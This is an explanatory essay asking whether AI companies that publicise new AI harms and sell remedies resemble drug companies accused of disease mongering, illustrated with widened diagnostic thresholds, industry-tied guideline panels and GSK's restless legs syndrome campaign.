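# Disease mongering and AI: do companies that name new AI harms sell the remedy the way drug companies did?

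## What is disease mongering, and why compare AI companies to it?

Disease mongering means widening what counts as illness in order to sell treatment. The American health writer Lynn Payer popularized the idea in her 1992 book *Disease-Mongers*. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book accuses sellers of medicine of persuading healthy people that they are sick, and slightly ill people that they are very sick. Critics of the AI industry now similarly accuse some companies of naming a new danger from AI, spreading alarm about it, and profiting from the alarm.

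Payer blamed drug companies and doctors who wanted more customers, but also medical writers who wanted stories, researchers who wanted grants, and makers of diagnostic devices who wanted to sell machines. Later authors concentrated on the drug companies. *Selling sickness* (Moynihan, Heath and Henry, 2002), an article in the medical journal BMJ, defined disease mongering as "widening the boundaries of treatable illness" to enlarge the market for whoever sells or provides the treatment, and this became the standard definition. It excludes a panel that widens a diagnosis but has nothing to gain from it, and a company that advertises a drug for a disease whose boundary nobody disputes.

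The definition is hard to apply. In *The Fight against Disease Mongering*, Moynihan and Henry (2006) conceded that "an adequate working definition remains elusive". Their example was premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual distress. The drug company Eli Lilly sponsored its promotion to help sell fluoxetine (Prozac) under the new name Sarafem. Some observers saw a serious psychiatric illness that was finally getting attention, while others thought the condition did not exist. Moynihan and Henry also admitted that their own views, formed from interviews and journalistic research, rested "more on opinion than evidence".

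*Confessions of a Disease Monger* (Phelps, 2006) is a reply to the charge by a doctor who took drug company money to teach colleagues how to recognise bipolar disorder, and used it to treat patients without insurance. Hundreds of people had written to thank Phelps for explaining a broader version of the diagnosis. Their letters are some evidence in Phelps's favour, but they can't settle the matter, because a person who never needed a diagnosis may have no way of finding out. Moynihan (2012) reports a different objection from the sociologist Nikolas Rose, who argued that it is too simple to picture patients as passive targets of marketing, since people also come to define themselves as in need of treatment.

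### Medicalisation, overdiagnosis and fraud

Medicalisation means treating an ordinary human problem as a medical one, whether or not anyone profits. It can do a great deal of good. *Medicalisation and Overdiagnosis* (Van Dijk, Faber and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of childbirth, where medical care has made mothers and babies less likely to die. The paper also uses childbirth to show that more care can stop reducing deaths. According to the World Health Organization, caesarean rates above 15% of births do not reduce deaths across a population any further. In 2010, the rate in European countries ranged from 14.8% in Iceland to 52.2% in Cyprus.

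Overdiagnosis is a correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the person. It can happen without anyone intending it, and it is difficult to prove. Carter (2017), in *Overdiagnosis*, points out that a rising number of diagnoses is not enough to prove it, because researchers also need to know what good and harm the diagnoses did. Similarly, a steep rise in reports of an AI failure could mean that the failure is spreading, that people have started to look for it, or that the label now covers more cases.

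Disease mongering also differs from fraud, in which the seller knows that the cure does not work or that the buyer does not have the condition. Disease mongering seldom needs such a lie, because the condition is usually real for some people. Restless legs syndrome disables a minority of those who have it, and the hip fractures that osteoporosis drugs aim to prevent are a serious problem. Moynihan therefore insists that criticising the promotion of a condition does not mean denying that it exists. The dispute is over who should count as having it. Company funding alone does not prove disease mongering either, since Moynihan and Henry thought that industry-funded campaigns about HIV/AIDS had "surely been valuable".

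### The pattern in five steps

In *Giving Legs to Restless Legs*, Woloshin and Schwartz (2006) searched news stories for three elements of disease mongering: exaggerated numbers of sufferers, calls for more diagnosis, and the suggestion that everyone with the condition needs treatment. Moynihan and colleagues also describe how companies shape definitions and recruit allies. Together, these make a sequence of five steps.

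1. Draw the boundary wide. One way is to shrink the definition of health until normal experiences count as symptoms. Another is to stretch the definition of disease to cover early, mild and symptomless forms, for instance by treating a risk factor such as high cholesterol as a disease in itself.
2. Name the condition. Drug companies hire advertising agencies that specialise in "condition branding". Moynihan describes one communications firm's plan to make irritable bowel syndrome a "credible, common and concrete disease" in the eyes of doctors and the public, to help sell a drug called alosetron.
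3. Publicise it as common and missed. In a 2004 magazine advertisement, Eli Lilly told Americans that many adults had attention deficit disorder without recognising it, because they mistook the symptoms for a stressful life.
4. Recruit experts and patient groups. Moynihan and colleagues found informal alliances of company staff, doctors and consumer groups that presented their condition as "widespread, serious, and treatable". They allowed that everyone involved might have honourable motives.
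5. Sell the treatment, to mild cases as well as severe ones. Promoters play down the chance that the problem will pass by itself, or that people could cope without a drug.

Honest public health campaigns also follow steps two, three and four. A health ministry that faces a new virus will name it, warn that people are missing the signs, and put doctors on television. The sequence becomes suspicious when somebody has defined the problem too broadly and a sale depends on that definition.

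### What a moving boundary does to the numbers

Three terms from medical screening help explain why the boundary matters. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition under a stated definition. A false positive is a person without the condition whom a test flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 20 have a certain disorder under a strict definition, a prevalence of 2%. A test correctly flags 18 of the 20, but it also flags 98 of the 980 people without the disorder, or one in ten. Only 18 of the 116 people flagged have the disorder, so the test's positive predictive value is about 16%.

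Now suppose that 90 of the healthy people have mild symptoms, and that 70 of those 90 were flagged. A new definition counts mild symptoms as the disorder.

| | Strict definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disorder | 20 | 110 |
| Prevalence | 2% | 11% |
| People flagged by the test | 116 | 116 |
| Flagged people who have the disorder | 18 | 88 |
| False positives | 98 | 28 |
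| Positive predictive value | 16% | 76% |

The market is now more than five times as large, and a poor test has become a fairly good one, even though nobody's health has changed and the test has flagged exactly the same people. If those 70 people would never have been harmed by their mild symptoms, they are now overdiagnosed instead of false positives. The treatment may look better too. *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* describes how more sensitive tests pick up milder cases, which do well after treatment, and the good results encourage still more sensitive tests. This cycle can occur without anyone acting in bad faith.

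The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a chatbot wrote 20 of 1,000 student essays, a detector with the same error rates would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 essays that students wrote themselves. The seller could improve the detector's score by also counting essays as machine-written if students used AI to tidy the grammar.

### Developers and tool sellers

Two kinds of AI company might gain from exaggerated AI harms. Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and sell AI models. Tool sellers offer detection, protection or training against problems caused by AI, usually other companies' AI.

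Like a drug company, a tool seller depends for its income on how many customers believe they have the problem, and it often supplies the information they use to decide. In computer security, where many tool sellers work, the researcher who blogs as ramimac writes that vendors produce much of the research that shapes how the field understands threats, and that some of it "seems written mostly to spook executives into signing purchase orders". A former employee of the analyst firm Gartner, writing in SecurityWeek, blames sales targets for pressuring marketers to exaggerate. Buyers struggle to check what vendors tell them. In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser (2026) complains of overlapping product categories and of vendors who name products "after ambitions rather than capabilities". These are practitioners' impressions of an incentive, and they don't show how often sellers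 act on it.

Developers have more complicated motives. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists what companies gain from talk of existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity. Such talk makes the technology look powerful, which helps attract publicity and investors. It also gives executives a leading voice in rule-making, may bring in red tape that only large firms can afford, and draws attention away from matters such as low pay. None of these gains comes from selling a treatment, so a developer acts like the drug company only when it also sells a remedy, such as a security product or restricted access to a model that defends against what similar models can do.

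Developers also have a reason to play down the dangers of AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a powerful industry facing regulation gains by denying risks and delaying action, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. A drug company can talk up a disease freely because it did not make the disease, whereas a developer that talks up the dangers of AI is talking about its own product. Fortune (2026) describes an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. In the magazine's judgement, the public came away thinking that all AI companies, Anthropic included, were bringing about a dystopia, not that Anthropic was the honest one.

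Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives play up future catastrophes so that present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. The evidence is mostly that executives issued their warnings in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That timing fits sincere alarm about fast-improving models as well as it fits a strategy of distraction, and both motives could operate at once.

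### Published work on the comparison

Scholars have hardly begun to apply the idea of disease mongering to AI companies. The closest study, Moezzi and Hofmann's *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined how four companies market software that looks for disease in dental X-rays. One of them, Pearl AI, told dentists that its product raised patients' acceptance of proposed crowns by 34% and that its images made it "harder for patients to question" a treatment plan. Moezzi and Hofmann selected material that touched on persuasion or revenue, so their study cannot show how typical such material is, and they did not measure what happened to patients. More importantly, the study concerns the familiar kind of disease mongering, with AI used to help sell dental treatment. It does not address whether anyone exaggerates the failures of AI itself.

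Other writers make related charges under other names. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) uses the sociological term "moral panic", meaning public outrage far out of proportion to the harm, and says that the elites who sell AI cultivate the alarm. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* calls the practice "doom trolling" and argues that a company that believed its own warnings would stop work at once. The blogger vonnik comes closest to the medical comparison, writing briefly, and without offering evidence, about people who invent the problem of human-level AI "in order to occupy the role of savior". An unsigned web essay, *The Great AI Hacking Panic*, accuses Silicon Valley in its subtitle of selling both the disease and the cure. The accusation is common but has had little case-by-case testing.

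### What would count for and against

Motive is a poor place to start. Moynihan and Henry noted that even inside a drug company, research staff may share the doubts of outside critics while the marketers carry on regardless. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* describes a split among security professionals over the reports that AI developers publish about attackers who misuse their models. Some learn from the reports, and others dismiss them as marketing noise. People can check the answers to four other questions.

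The comparison is stronger if a company selling the remedy, or experts it pays, defined the harm broadly enough to include ordinary cases, and weaker if people with nothing to sell did so. One example of the weaker case is "AI psychosis", a label for delusions that develop around chatbot use. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) finds no robust evidence that the condition is new to psychiatry, but sees a case for keeping the term because it puts pressure on AI companies. The label may well be too broad, but the paper isn't defending it to sell a remedy.

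One test for disease mongering is whether people who don't profit from the result find as many cases as the seller did. If they apply a strict definition and count far fewer, that is evidence of mongering. If they count as many or more, the seller was right, however much it stood to gain. Such independent checks may be hard to get. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that technology companies restrict access to the data researchers need, and that the norms for disclosing industry funding are lax. Without an independent check, we can't tell whether the seller exaggerated.

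The comparison depends partly on whether the remedy works, and for whom. If a product helps a few badly affected customers but its maker sells it to everyone, it fits the pattern of disease mongering better than a product that does nothing, which is closer to quackery. If the remedy works for most of its buyers, the comparison is weaker, even if frightening advertisements helped sell it.

In medicine, disease mongering harms the healthy person who accepts a diagnosis and then bears the label, the worry and the side effects. A company that buys security software it did not need mostly loses money. A student wrongly accused of cheating because of a detector can lose much more, and did not choose the product.

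## How does a diagnosis get wider, and do drug companies cause it?

Panels of medical experts decide who counts as having a disease, so drug companies cannot redefine one by themselves. The panels usually work for a government agency or a professional society, and they publish guidelines that doctors follow. But companies pay many of these experts for advice, lectures and research, and critics suspect that the money is one reason definitions keep widening.

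Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, measured both the widening of disease definitions and the panels' ties to industry. They started from the costliest diseases and the drugs with the highest sales in the United States, and identified 14 common conditions that a panel had recently redefined. For each condition they took the latest publication from between 2000 and early 2013, except that asthma and high cholesterol had two each, making 16 in total. All six authors judged whether the changes in each publication would widen or narrow the definition. They found that ten would widen it, one would narrow it, and five had an unclear effect.

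### Three ways to widen a diagnosis

Some panels created a "pre-disease", a label for people who may fall ill later. In 2011, a panel on Alzheimer's disease proposed two such labels, "predementia" and, for research only, "preclinical" Alzheimer's disease.

Other panels lowered a threshold, which can be a rule instead of a number. For example, the panel revising the mood disorders section of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, proposed dropping a rule that had excluded bereaved people from a diagnosis of depression.

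The remaining way to widen a diagnosis is to make it earlier or with a more sensitive test. In 2012, a panel rewrote the definition of a heart attack to account for new tests that detect more cases. The panel acknowledged that the change might affect patients' state of mind, life insurance and careers.

A diagnosis can also widen without a panel changing the diagnostic criteria. *Widening Disease Definitions*, an article for family doctors, gives autism as an example. Between 1990 and 2020, the difference in symptoms between children with and without the diagnosis shrank, which suggests that doctors had started diagnosing milder cases. The share of American eight-year-olds with the diagnosis rose from 0.67% in 2000 to 1.85% in 2016. The article lists benefits such as better access to support at school, and harms such as the stigma of a lifelong label.

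The panels in the 2013 study gave medical reasons for their changes. Some cited new evidence that people whom doctors had considered normal were at risk. Others wanted simpler rules, or a standard definition for research. Only six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms, only one publication referred to overdiagnosis, and no panel assessed the harms rigorously. The panel on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder named a rise in prevalence as the main drawback of its proposal, but expected the rise to be negligible.

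### Why a small shift adds so many patients

Doctors diagnose many conditions when a measurement, such as blood pressure, passes a threshold. More people have readings near the average than far from it, so as the threshold moves towards the average, each equal step brings more people into the diagnosis than the last.

Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues calculated the effect in *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis* (2025), using a survey of American adults from 2017–2020. Their percentages for systolic blood pressure, the upper number in a reading, give the following counts per 1,000 adults.

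| Threshold (mmHg) | Adults above the threshold | Added by the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 140 | – |
| 130 | 270 | 130 |
| 120 | 500 | 230 |
| 110 | 750 | 250 |

Lowering the blood pressure threshold from 140 to 130, a change of only 7%, nearly doubles the number of patients. Similarly, lowering the blood sugar threshold from 126 to 100 raises the share of adults who meet it from 12% to 61%.

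Experts made several such changes in the late 1990s. *Changing The Rules*, by Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, lists how many Americans each one affected. The percentages in the last column are from *The creation of the health consumer* (Iriart, Franco and Merhy, 2011).

| Condition | Old threshold | New threshold | People added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (fasting blood sugar, mg/dL) | 140 | 126 | over 1.6 million | 14% |
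| Hypertension calling for drugs (mmHg) | 160/100 | 140/90 | 13 million | 35% |
| High cholesterol (mg/dL) | 240 | 200 | 42 million | 86% |

The hypertension row records a change in treatment. Before 1997, the national committee already recommended drugs for mild hypertension but accepted that some doctors would hold off on prescribing them if the patient had no other major risks. In 1997 it stopped making that allowance.

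These estimates go back to a 1999 paper by Schwartz and Woloshin, *Changing disease definitions*, which used a national health survey from 1988–1994. The paper also covered a lower cut-off for overweight. Moynihan and colleagues quote it as saying that the four changes together would "ultimately label 75% of the adult U.S. population as diseased". Iriart and colleagues write that the changes made 140.6 million "additional" people eligible for a diagnosis. They almost certainly misread the figure, because 75% of American adults at the time was about 140 million people, and that total includes everyone who was already a patient.

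Lowering a diagnostic threshold adds people with the mildest form of the condition, who have the least to gain from treatment. The cholesterol threshold fell after a 1998 trial in people whose levels had until then counted as normal. Over five years, 5% of the untreated group had a first major heart problem, compared with 3% of the treated group, so treatment helped two people in every 100. Welch and colleagues extended these results to 24 years, roughly the participants' remaining life expectancy, assuming that the benefit lasts that long. They estimated that of 100 people treated, eight would avoid a heart problem, 14 would have one anyway, and 78 would never have had one. Many people would happily take a pill for an eight in 100 chance of avoiding a heart problem, and Welch and colleagues accept that there is no right answer about whether to take it.

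Treatment can also do serious harm. Welch prescribed a standard dose of a diabetes drug to a 74-year-old man who had no symptoms and whose blood sugar was only moderately high. Six months later, the man's blood sugar fell so low that he blacked out while driving and broke his neck. He recovered and stopped taking the drug. At 90, he still had no complications from diabetes.

### Prehypertension

In 2003 an American panel introduced the term "prehypertension" for blood pressure between 120/80 and 139/89, which doctors had regarded as normal. The panel cited studies linking pressures in this range to a higher risk of later disease. In a 2017–2020 survey, 36% of American adults had an upper reading between 120 and 139.

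Nine of the panel's 11 members had financial ties to industry, and about half of those nine had ties to 12 or more companies. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold blood pressure drugs, each had ties to eight of the 11.

Researchers then tested a treatment for the new condition by giving people with prehypertension either candesartan, which lowers blood pressure, or a placebo. After two years, 14% of the people on the drug had developed hypertension, compared with 40% of those on the placebo. Welch and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a drug that lowers blood pressure will keep people below a blood pressure threshold. Both groups then took a placebo for two more years, and the gap narrowed. By the end, 53% of the people who had taken the drug had developed hypertension, compared with 63% of those who had taken only the placebo. The trial did not establish whether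 treating prehypertension prevents heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

This looks like a textbook case of disease mongering, with a new label, a huge potential market, and experts who took money from the companies that stood to gain, but a later decision makes it harder to blame the companies. In 2017 a new panel dropped the term "prehypertension" and lowered the threshold for hypertension itself from 140/90 to 130/80, so many people with prehypertension now had the full disease. None of the panel's 21 members had ties to industry related to blood pressure. Carey and Whelton give two reasons for the change in *Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults*. People in the reclassified range had about twice the risk of heart and circulatory disease of people with normal pressure, and recent trials had shown a benefit from lowering the upper reading below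 130.

The 2017 panel also advised most of the newly diagnosed to change their diet and habits, and reserved drugs for those at higher risk. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, a paper on the guideline's potential impact in China, reports estimates for the United States by Paul Muntner and colleagues. They estimated that the guideline raised the share of adults with hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%, but the share advised to take drugs only from 34.3% to 36.2%. Drug makers could still gain from people already taking blood pressure drugs. The share of these patients above their target rose from 39% under the old guideline to 53.4% under the new one, which gave doctors a reason to prescribe more.

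Doctors did not always prescribe what the panel recommended. Jafari (2026), in *Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA hypertension guidelines on antihypertensive prescribing*, compared prescriptions from 2013–2017 with those from 2018–2022. The panel had favoured pills that combine two drugs for patients far above their blood pressure target, but use of such pills fell from 22% to 16% of treated patients. Use of angiotensin receptor blockers, a class of single drugs, rose from 18% to 26%. Jafari included only people who were already refilling prescriptions, so the study can't show whether the lower threshold put more people on drugs.

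### How common are industry ties on panels?

Industry ties like those on the 2003 blood pressure panel were common. In the 2013 study, 14 panels had published disclosures. An average of 75% of their members had industry ties, and people with ties led 12 of the panels. Members with ties typically had ties to seven companies. On a panel for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, three companies with drugs for the disease each had ties to 11 of the 12 members. The US Institute of Medicine had advised keeping most people with such ties off panels, but panels that published in 2012, after that advice, had about as many of them as earlier panels.

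*A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that a new disclosure policy had not reduced financial ties to industry among the people revising the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual. Nearly 70% of the task force for the fifth edition had ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition, according to an editorial on the findings, *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012).

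These studies relied on what panel members declared. For *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (BMJ, 2024), Davis, Diianni and colleagues instead used a federal database in which companies must report their payments to doctors. They looked up the 92 American physicians who had served on the panels or task force for the DSM-5-TR, a 2022 revision. Between 2016 and 2019, 55 of them (60%) received a total of $14.2 million from industry.

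The Hospitalist (2024) reports that 71% of the total was research funding, and that the amount per person ranged from under $14 to $2.7 million. The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the manual, replied that it had required everyone involved to disclose their income and had reviewed text by people with conflicts of interest. It did not make those disclosures public, although it had for the previous edition.

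The panel members were probably paid more often than the average doctor, but the difference is not dramatic. Sixty per cent of them received industry payments within four years. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, notes that 57% of all eligible American physicians received at least one between 2013 and 2022. The large research grants and speaking fees are more worrying than the percentage. Lexchin also cites a review of 37 studies covering 14,764 guideline authors, of whom 45% had a conflict of interest. The figure in individual studies ranged from 6% to 100%, so experts without ties exist, though perhaps not in every specialty.

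### Does the money cause the widening?

Moynihan and colleagues wrote that their data could not link panel members' ties to drug companies with wider definitions, because they had no comparison group of panels without ties. One panel they studied, on anaemia in chronic kidney disease, narrowed the definition to bring it into line with the World Health Organization's, even though 15 of its 17 members (88%) had ties. Thirteen had ties to Amgen, which sold a drug for the condition.

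The figures for the other panels show no obvious link either. An average of 72% of members had ties on panels that widened a definition, compared with 73% on panels that narrowed one or whose effect was unclear. The averages cover the 14 publications with usable figures in the study. The mood disorders panel counts in both groups because it widened the definition of depression, but its effect on bipolar disorder was unclear. With so few panels, a real effect could easily go unnoticed.

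The two blood pressure panels come closer to a comparison. In 2003, a panel with many industry ties created the category of prehypertension, and a later panel with no relevant ties widened the definition of hypertension itself. So a definition can widen without company money on the panel. We can't conclude that the money made no difference in 2003, though, because the second panel had trial results that the first did not.

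Specialists may widen definitions even when nobody pays them. Allen Frances, who chaired the task force for the fourth edition of the DSM, told The Hospitalist that financial conflicts are "a much smaller problem" than specialists' attachment to their own subject. He thinks people with an intense interest in a diagnosis will always favour expanding it. Paul Glasziou, a co-author of the 2013 study, similarly notes in InSight+'s *Diagnosis creep* that diabetes panels consist largely of diabetes specialists. Welch and colleagues accept that many panel members are "true believers" afraid of missing anyone they could help, but think the money may lead them to overestimate the benefits.

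The same problem will arise with AI. When a security company's staff define a new kind of attack too broadly, they may do so because it benefits the company, or because people who spend their careers on a danger tend to see it everywhere.

There is better evidence that money affects what doctors think of particular drugs. Lexchin describes a dispute over the safety of calcium-channel blockers, a type of heart drug. Among authors who defended the drugs, 96% had financial relationships with the manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. Companies may have hired doctors who already liked the drugs, but experiments avoid that problem. In one randomised trial, researchers showed medical students small promotional items for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. The students came to view Lipitor more favourably than a competitor at a school that did not restrict drug marketing,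 but the effect was reversed at a school that did.

Payments to panel members don't necessarily change how panels vote. Lurie and colleagues, whose study the 2013 paper cites, found no significant correlation between the financial conflicts of experts advising the US drug regulator and the outcomes of their votes. Companies can also influence a definition without paying anyone on the panel, for example by funding the research that the panel reads.

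Industry money may well widen definitions, but nobody has shown by how much, and some would have widened without it. A wider definition isn't necessarily bad, either. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014), in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, accept that lower thresholds and earlier treatment have improved health in many cases. They want panels to show, ideally with randomised trials, that new criteria will reduce illness or death. Gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy, shows why. According to Tikkinen and colleagues, wider criteria doubled the number of women diagnosed, but neither mothers nor babies were any healthier. That is a good reason to doubt the wider definition, whether or not drug companies paid the people who wrote it.

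## What happens when a condition is advertised together with its drug?

A wider definition brings in customers only once patients and doctors hear about it. Drug companies therefore advertise conditions as well as drugs, sometimes years before they are allowed to sell a treatment. In the early 2000s, the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) did this for restless legs syndrome. Baron's *Consumer Awareness or Disease Mongering* (2008), a teaching case from Stanford's business school, covers the campaign.

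People with restless legs syndrome feel an urge to move their legs, usually along with an unpleasant sensation. The urge starts or gets worse when they rest, eases when they move, and comes mainly at night. GSK did not invent the syndrome. Its press release *Requip (ropinirole HCl) Tablets Significantly Improve Symptoms of Restless Legs Syndrome* credits the neurologist Karl Ekbom with identifying it in the early 1940s. But doctors have no objective test for it, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's draft guideline *Treatment of Restless Legs Syndrome and Periodic Limb Movement Disorder* (2024). Because symptoms range from occasional trouble during long periods of sitting to discomfort almost around the clock, it is easy to disagree about who needs treatment.

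### GSK's campaign

GSK already sold ropinirole, under the brand name Requip, for Parkinson's disease. The drug is a dopamine agonist, which imitates the brain chemical dopamine. In 2003 GSK issued press releases about early trials of ropinirole for restless legs, which researchers were presenting at a neurology conference. Two months later, as Woloshin and Schwartz recount, the company announced that a "common yet under recognized disorder" was keeping Americans awake at night. Its evidence was an unpublished survey that it had paid for.

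*Conflicts of Interest and the Marketing of Requip* (2006), a blog post that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how GSK marketed restless legs syndrome and its drug ropinirole. The company advertised the syndrome in medical journals for months before it could sell the drug for it, and sent specialists to discuss it with general practitioners. In May 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration approved ropinirole, the first drug approved specifically for the syndrome. GSK then ran television advertisements and paid sleep specialists to talk to general practitioners over dinner at expensive restaurants. Philip Becker, a Texas doctor who had treated the syndrome for 25 years, gave about a dozen of these talks. He thought they had persuaded some doctors to take the disorder more seriously and to try GSK's drug.

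Patients who looked for information often found the Restless Legs Syndrome Foundation, a non-profit group. About 2,600 people a day visited its website before the television campaign, and about 4,500 a day two months into it. GSK gave the foundation at least $250,000 in 2005, and the foundation's annual report listed no other donor who gave more than $10,000.

In late 2006, Requip was on track for $500 million in sales that year. Some of those sales were for Parkinson's disease, so the total doesn't show how much the restless legs campaign earned.

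In September 2004, GSK began advertising restless legs syndrome to doctors in Britain, where it had no licence to sell ropinirole for the condition. The advertisements named no drug but suggested that patients might like to know about the website of the Ekbom Support Group, a small patient organisation. In October 2005 the group posted a news item that reported ropinirole was "safe and effective", and a newsletter that also mentioned the drug. A general practitioner complained to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which enforces the British drug industry's code of conduct.

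GSK replied that the group was independent and that the company had never given it money, only a broadband connection, headed stationery and help with a database. GSK also said it had not known about the new material, which appeared about a month before the advertisements stopped. The authority ruled against GSK and rejected its appeal. According to the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/1801/2/06 GENERAL PRACTITIONER v GLAXOSMITHKLINE*, a company that sends readers to a website becomes "inextricably linked" with what is on it. GSK had checked the site before the campaign began but did not check it again for 15 months.

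The authority did not object to awareness campaigns as such. In *CASE AUTH/1840/5/06 NO BREACH OF THE CODE*, it cleared a GSK poster for doctors' surgeries that asked patients whether they had an urge to move their legs and whether it was worse at night. It told anyone who answered yes to every question that they might have the syndrome and should ask their doctor.

### What newspapers told their readers

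Woloshin and Schwartz searched major newspapers from November 2003 to November 2005 and found 187 articles containing the phrase "restless legs". They excluded advice columns, passing mentions and articles about something else, which left 33 news articles about restless legs syndrome.

| What the 33 articles did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Said how common the syndrome is | almost two-thirds |
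| Questioned that estimate | none |
| Stressed serious consequences | nearly three-quarters |
| Described a person with severe symptoms | over 40% |
| Described a person whose symptoms were not very bothersome | none |
| Said that doctors fail to diagnose it | about half |
| Encouraged readers to diagnose themselves | one-quarter |
| Mentioned that doctors might overdiagnose it | none |

One-fifth of the articles referred readers to the foundation, and none of them mentioned GSK's money. Of the fifteen articles that named ropinirole, only five mentioned any side effect, and only one gave a figure for how often a side effect occurred. Reporters preferred anecdotes, including one from a patient who called ropinirole "a miracle drug for me".

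The study had no comparison group, such as articles about an illness that no company was promoting, so it can't show how much of this coverage GSK caused. Woloshin and Schwartz point out that journalists have their own reasons to like a story with suffering patients, ignorant doctors and a miracle cure, so GSK may have needed to do little more than supply the material.

### How many people have restless legs syndrome?

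Many reporters wrote that one in ten American adults had restless legs syndrome. The figure came from a telephone survey in Kentucky that used a single question. According to *Twist and Shout* (2000), a commentary on the survey, the question asked about unpleasant feelings in the legs at night that cause restlessness and disturb sleep. The researchers counted people as having the syndrome if they had these feelings on five or more nights a month. But people with leg cramps, or with nerve damage from diabetes, could also truthfully answer yes.

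Allen, Walters and colleagues were more careful in *Restless Legs Syndrome Prevalence and Impact* (2005). They interviewed 16,202 adults with questions covering all four diagnostic criteria, and asked how often the symptoms came and how distressing they were.

| Definition | Share of adults | Per 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to a single question | 10% | 100 |
| All four diagnostic criteria | 7% | 70 |
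| All four criteria, with moderate or severe distress at least twice a week | 2.7% | 27 |

Woloshin and Schwartz think medical treatment might be appropriate only for the last group. The popular figure of one in ten included nearly three other people for each person in that group. This comparison is rough because the 10% comes from a different survey.

GSK paid for the study by Allen and colleagues, as HealthDay's *Restless Legs Syndrome Often Undiagnosed* (2005) reported. The study produced the lowest of the three figures and appeared in a medical journal in June 2005. HealthDay nevertheless put the larger figure, "more than 7 percent", under its headline.

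Woloshin and Schwartz say even 2.7% may be too high, because people with leg trouble are more likely to agree to an interview about it. Sleep specialists have not lowered the estimate much since, and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's draft guideline puts clinically significant cases at 2–3% of adults.

### How well did ropinirole work?

GSK had to print the results of its trials on the drug's label. In a 12-week American trial, patients rated their symptoms on a 40-point scale. Scores improved by an average of 13.5 points on ropinirole and 9.8 on a placebo. The researchers counted an improvement of at least six points as a response.

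The table gives the label's figures per 100 people, as Woloshin and Schwartz report them. Dividing 100 by the difference between the two groups gives the number of people a doctor must treat to cause one extra case of each outcome.

| Outcome | Ropinirole | Placebo | Difference | People treated per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responded | 73 | 57 | 16 | 6 |
| Nausea | 40 | 8 | 32 | 3 |
| Dizziness | 11 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
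| Sleepiness | 12 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Fatigue | 8 | 4 | 4 | 25 |

If a doctor treats six people with the drug, about one will respond who would not have responded to a placebo, and the drug will make about two feel sick. Most of those who get better would also have improved on a placebo, but they have no way of knowing this, which helps explain the enthusiastic anecdotes.

Ropinirole may still be a reasonable choice for people with severe symptoms. Someone who has barely slept for years might gladly put up with nausea for a one in six chance of relief, and according to GSK's press release, most patients with side effects were not bothered enough to stop taking the drug. The trade-off is worse for people with mild symptoms. The label also left the effects of long-term use uncertain, because the longest trial lasted only 36 weeks and many patients would take the drug for years.

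### Branding a condition

Marketers had described this kind of campaign openly. In May 2003, Vince Parry, "Chief Branding Officer" at inChord, published *The Art of Branding a Condition* in a trade magazine for drug marketers. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills pointed out in *Profitably Inventing New Diseases* (2003) that his readers were also potential clients.

Companies normally use branding to set a product apart from its competitors. Parry explained that drug companies had also branded the disease that the product treats. When companies do this well, marketers and doctors share "a single story with a problem/solution structure", so a doctor who learns about the condition from the company also hears about the drug.

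According to Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, companies promote a condition to researchers, doctors, patients and regulators at the same time. They pay for experts, medical societies, patient groups, conferences and advertisements. Their aim is for people to think of the brand automatically when they think of the condition.

Some companies make a familiar complaint sound more serious. To sell a heartburn drug, Glaxo (now part of GSK) promoted heartburn as gastro-oesophageal reflux disease. It ran a publicity campaign called "Heartburn across America" and founded a Glaxo Institute for Digestive Health, which gave out research awards. Other companies try to make a condition less embarrassing. Pfizer called impotence "erectile dysfunction" when it marketed Viagra.

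A new name can also lead more people to think they have a condition. In *Branding Diseases to Sell Cures*, Landman cites the bioethicist Carl Elliott's example of the drug company Pharmacia, which sold its drug Detrol by rebranding urinary incontinence as "overactive bladder". People who often have to rush to the toilet but never leak would not call themselves incontinent, though they might well think their bladder is overactive.

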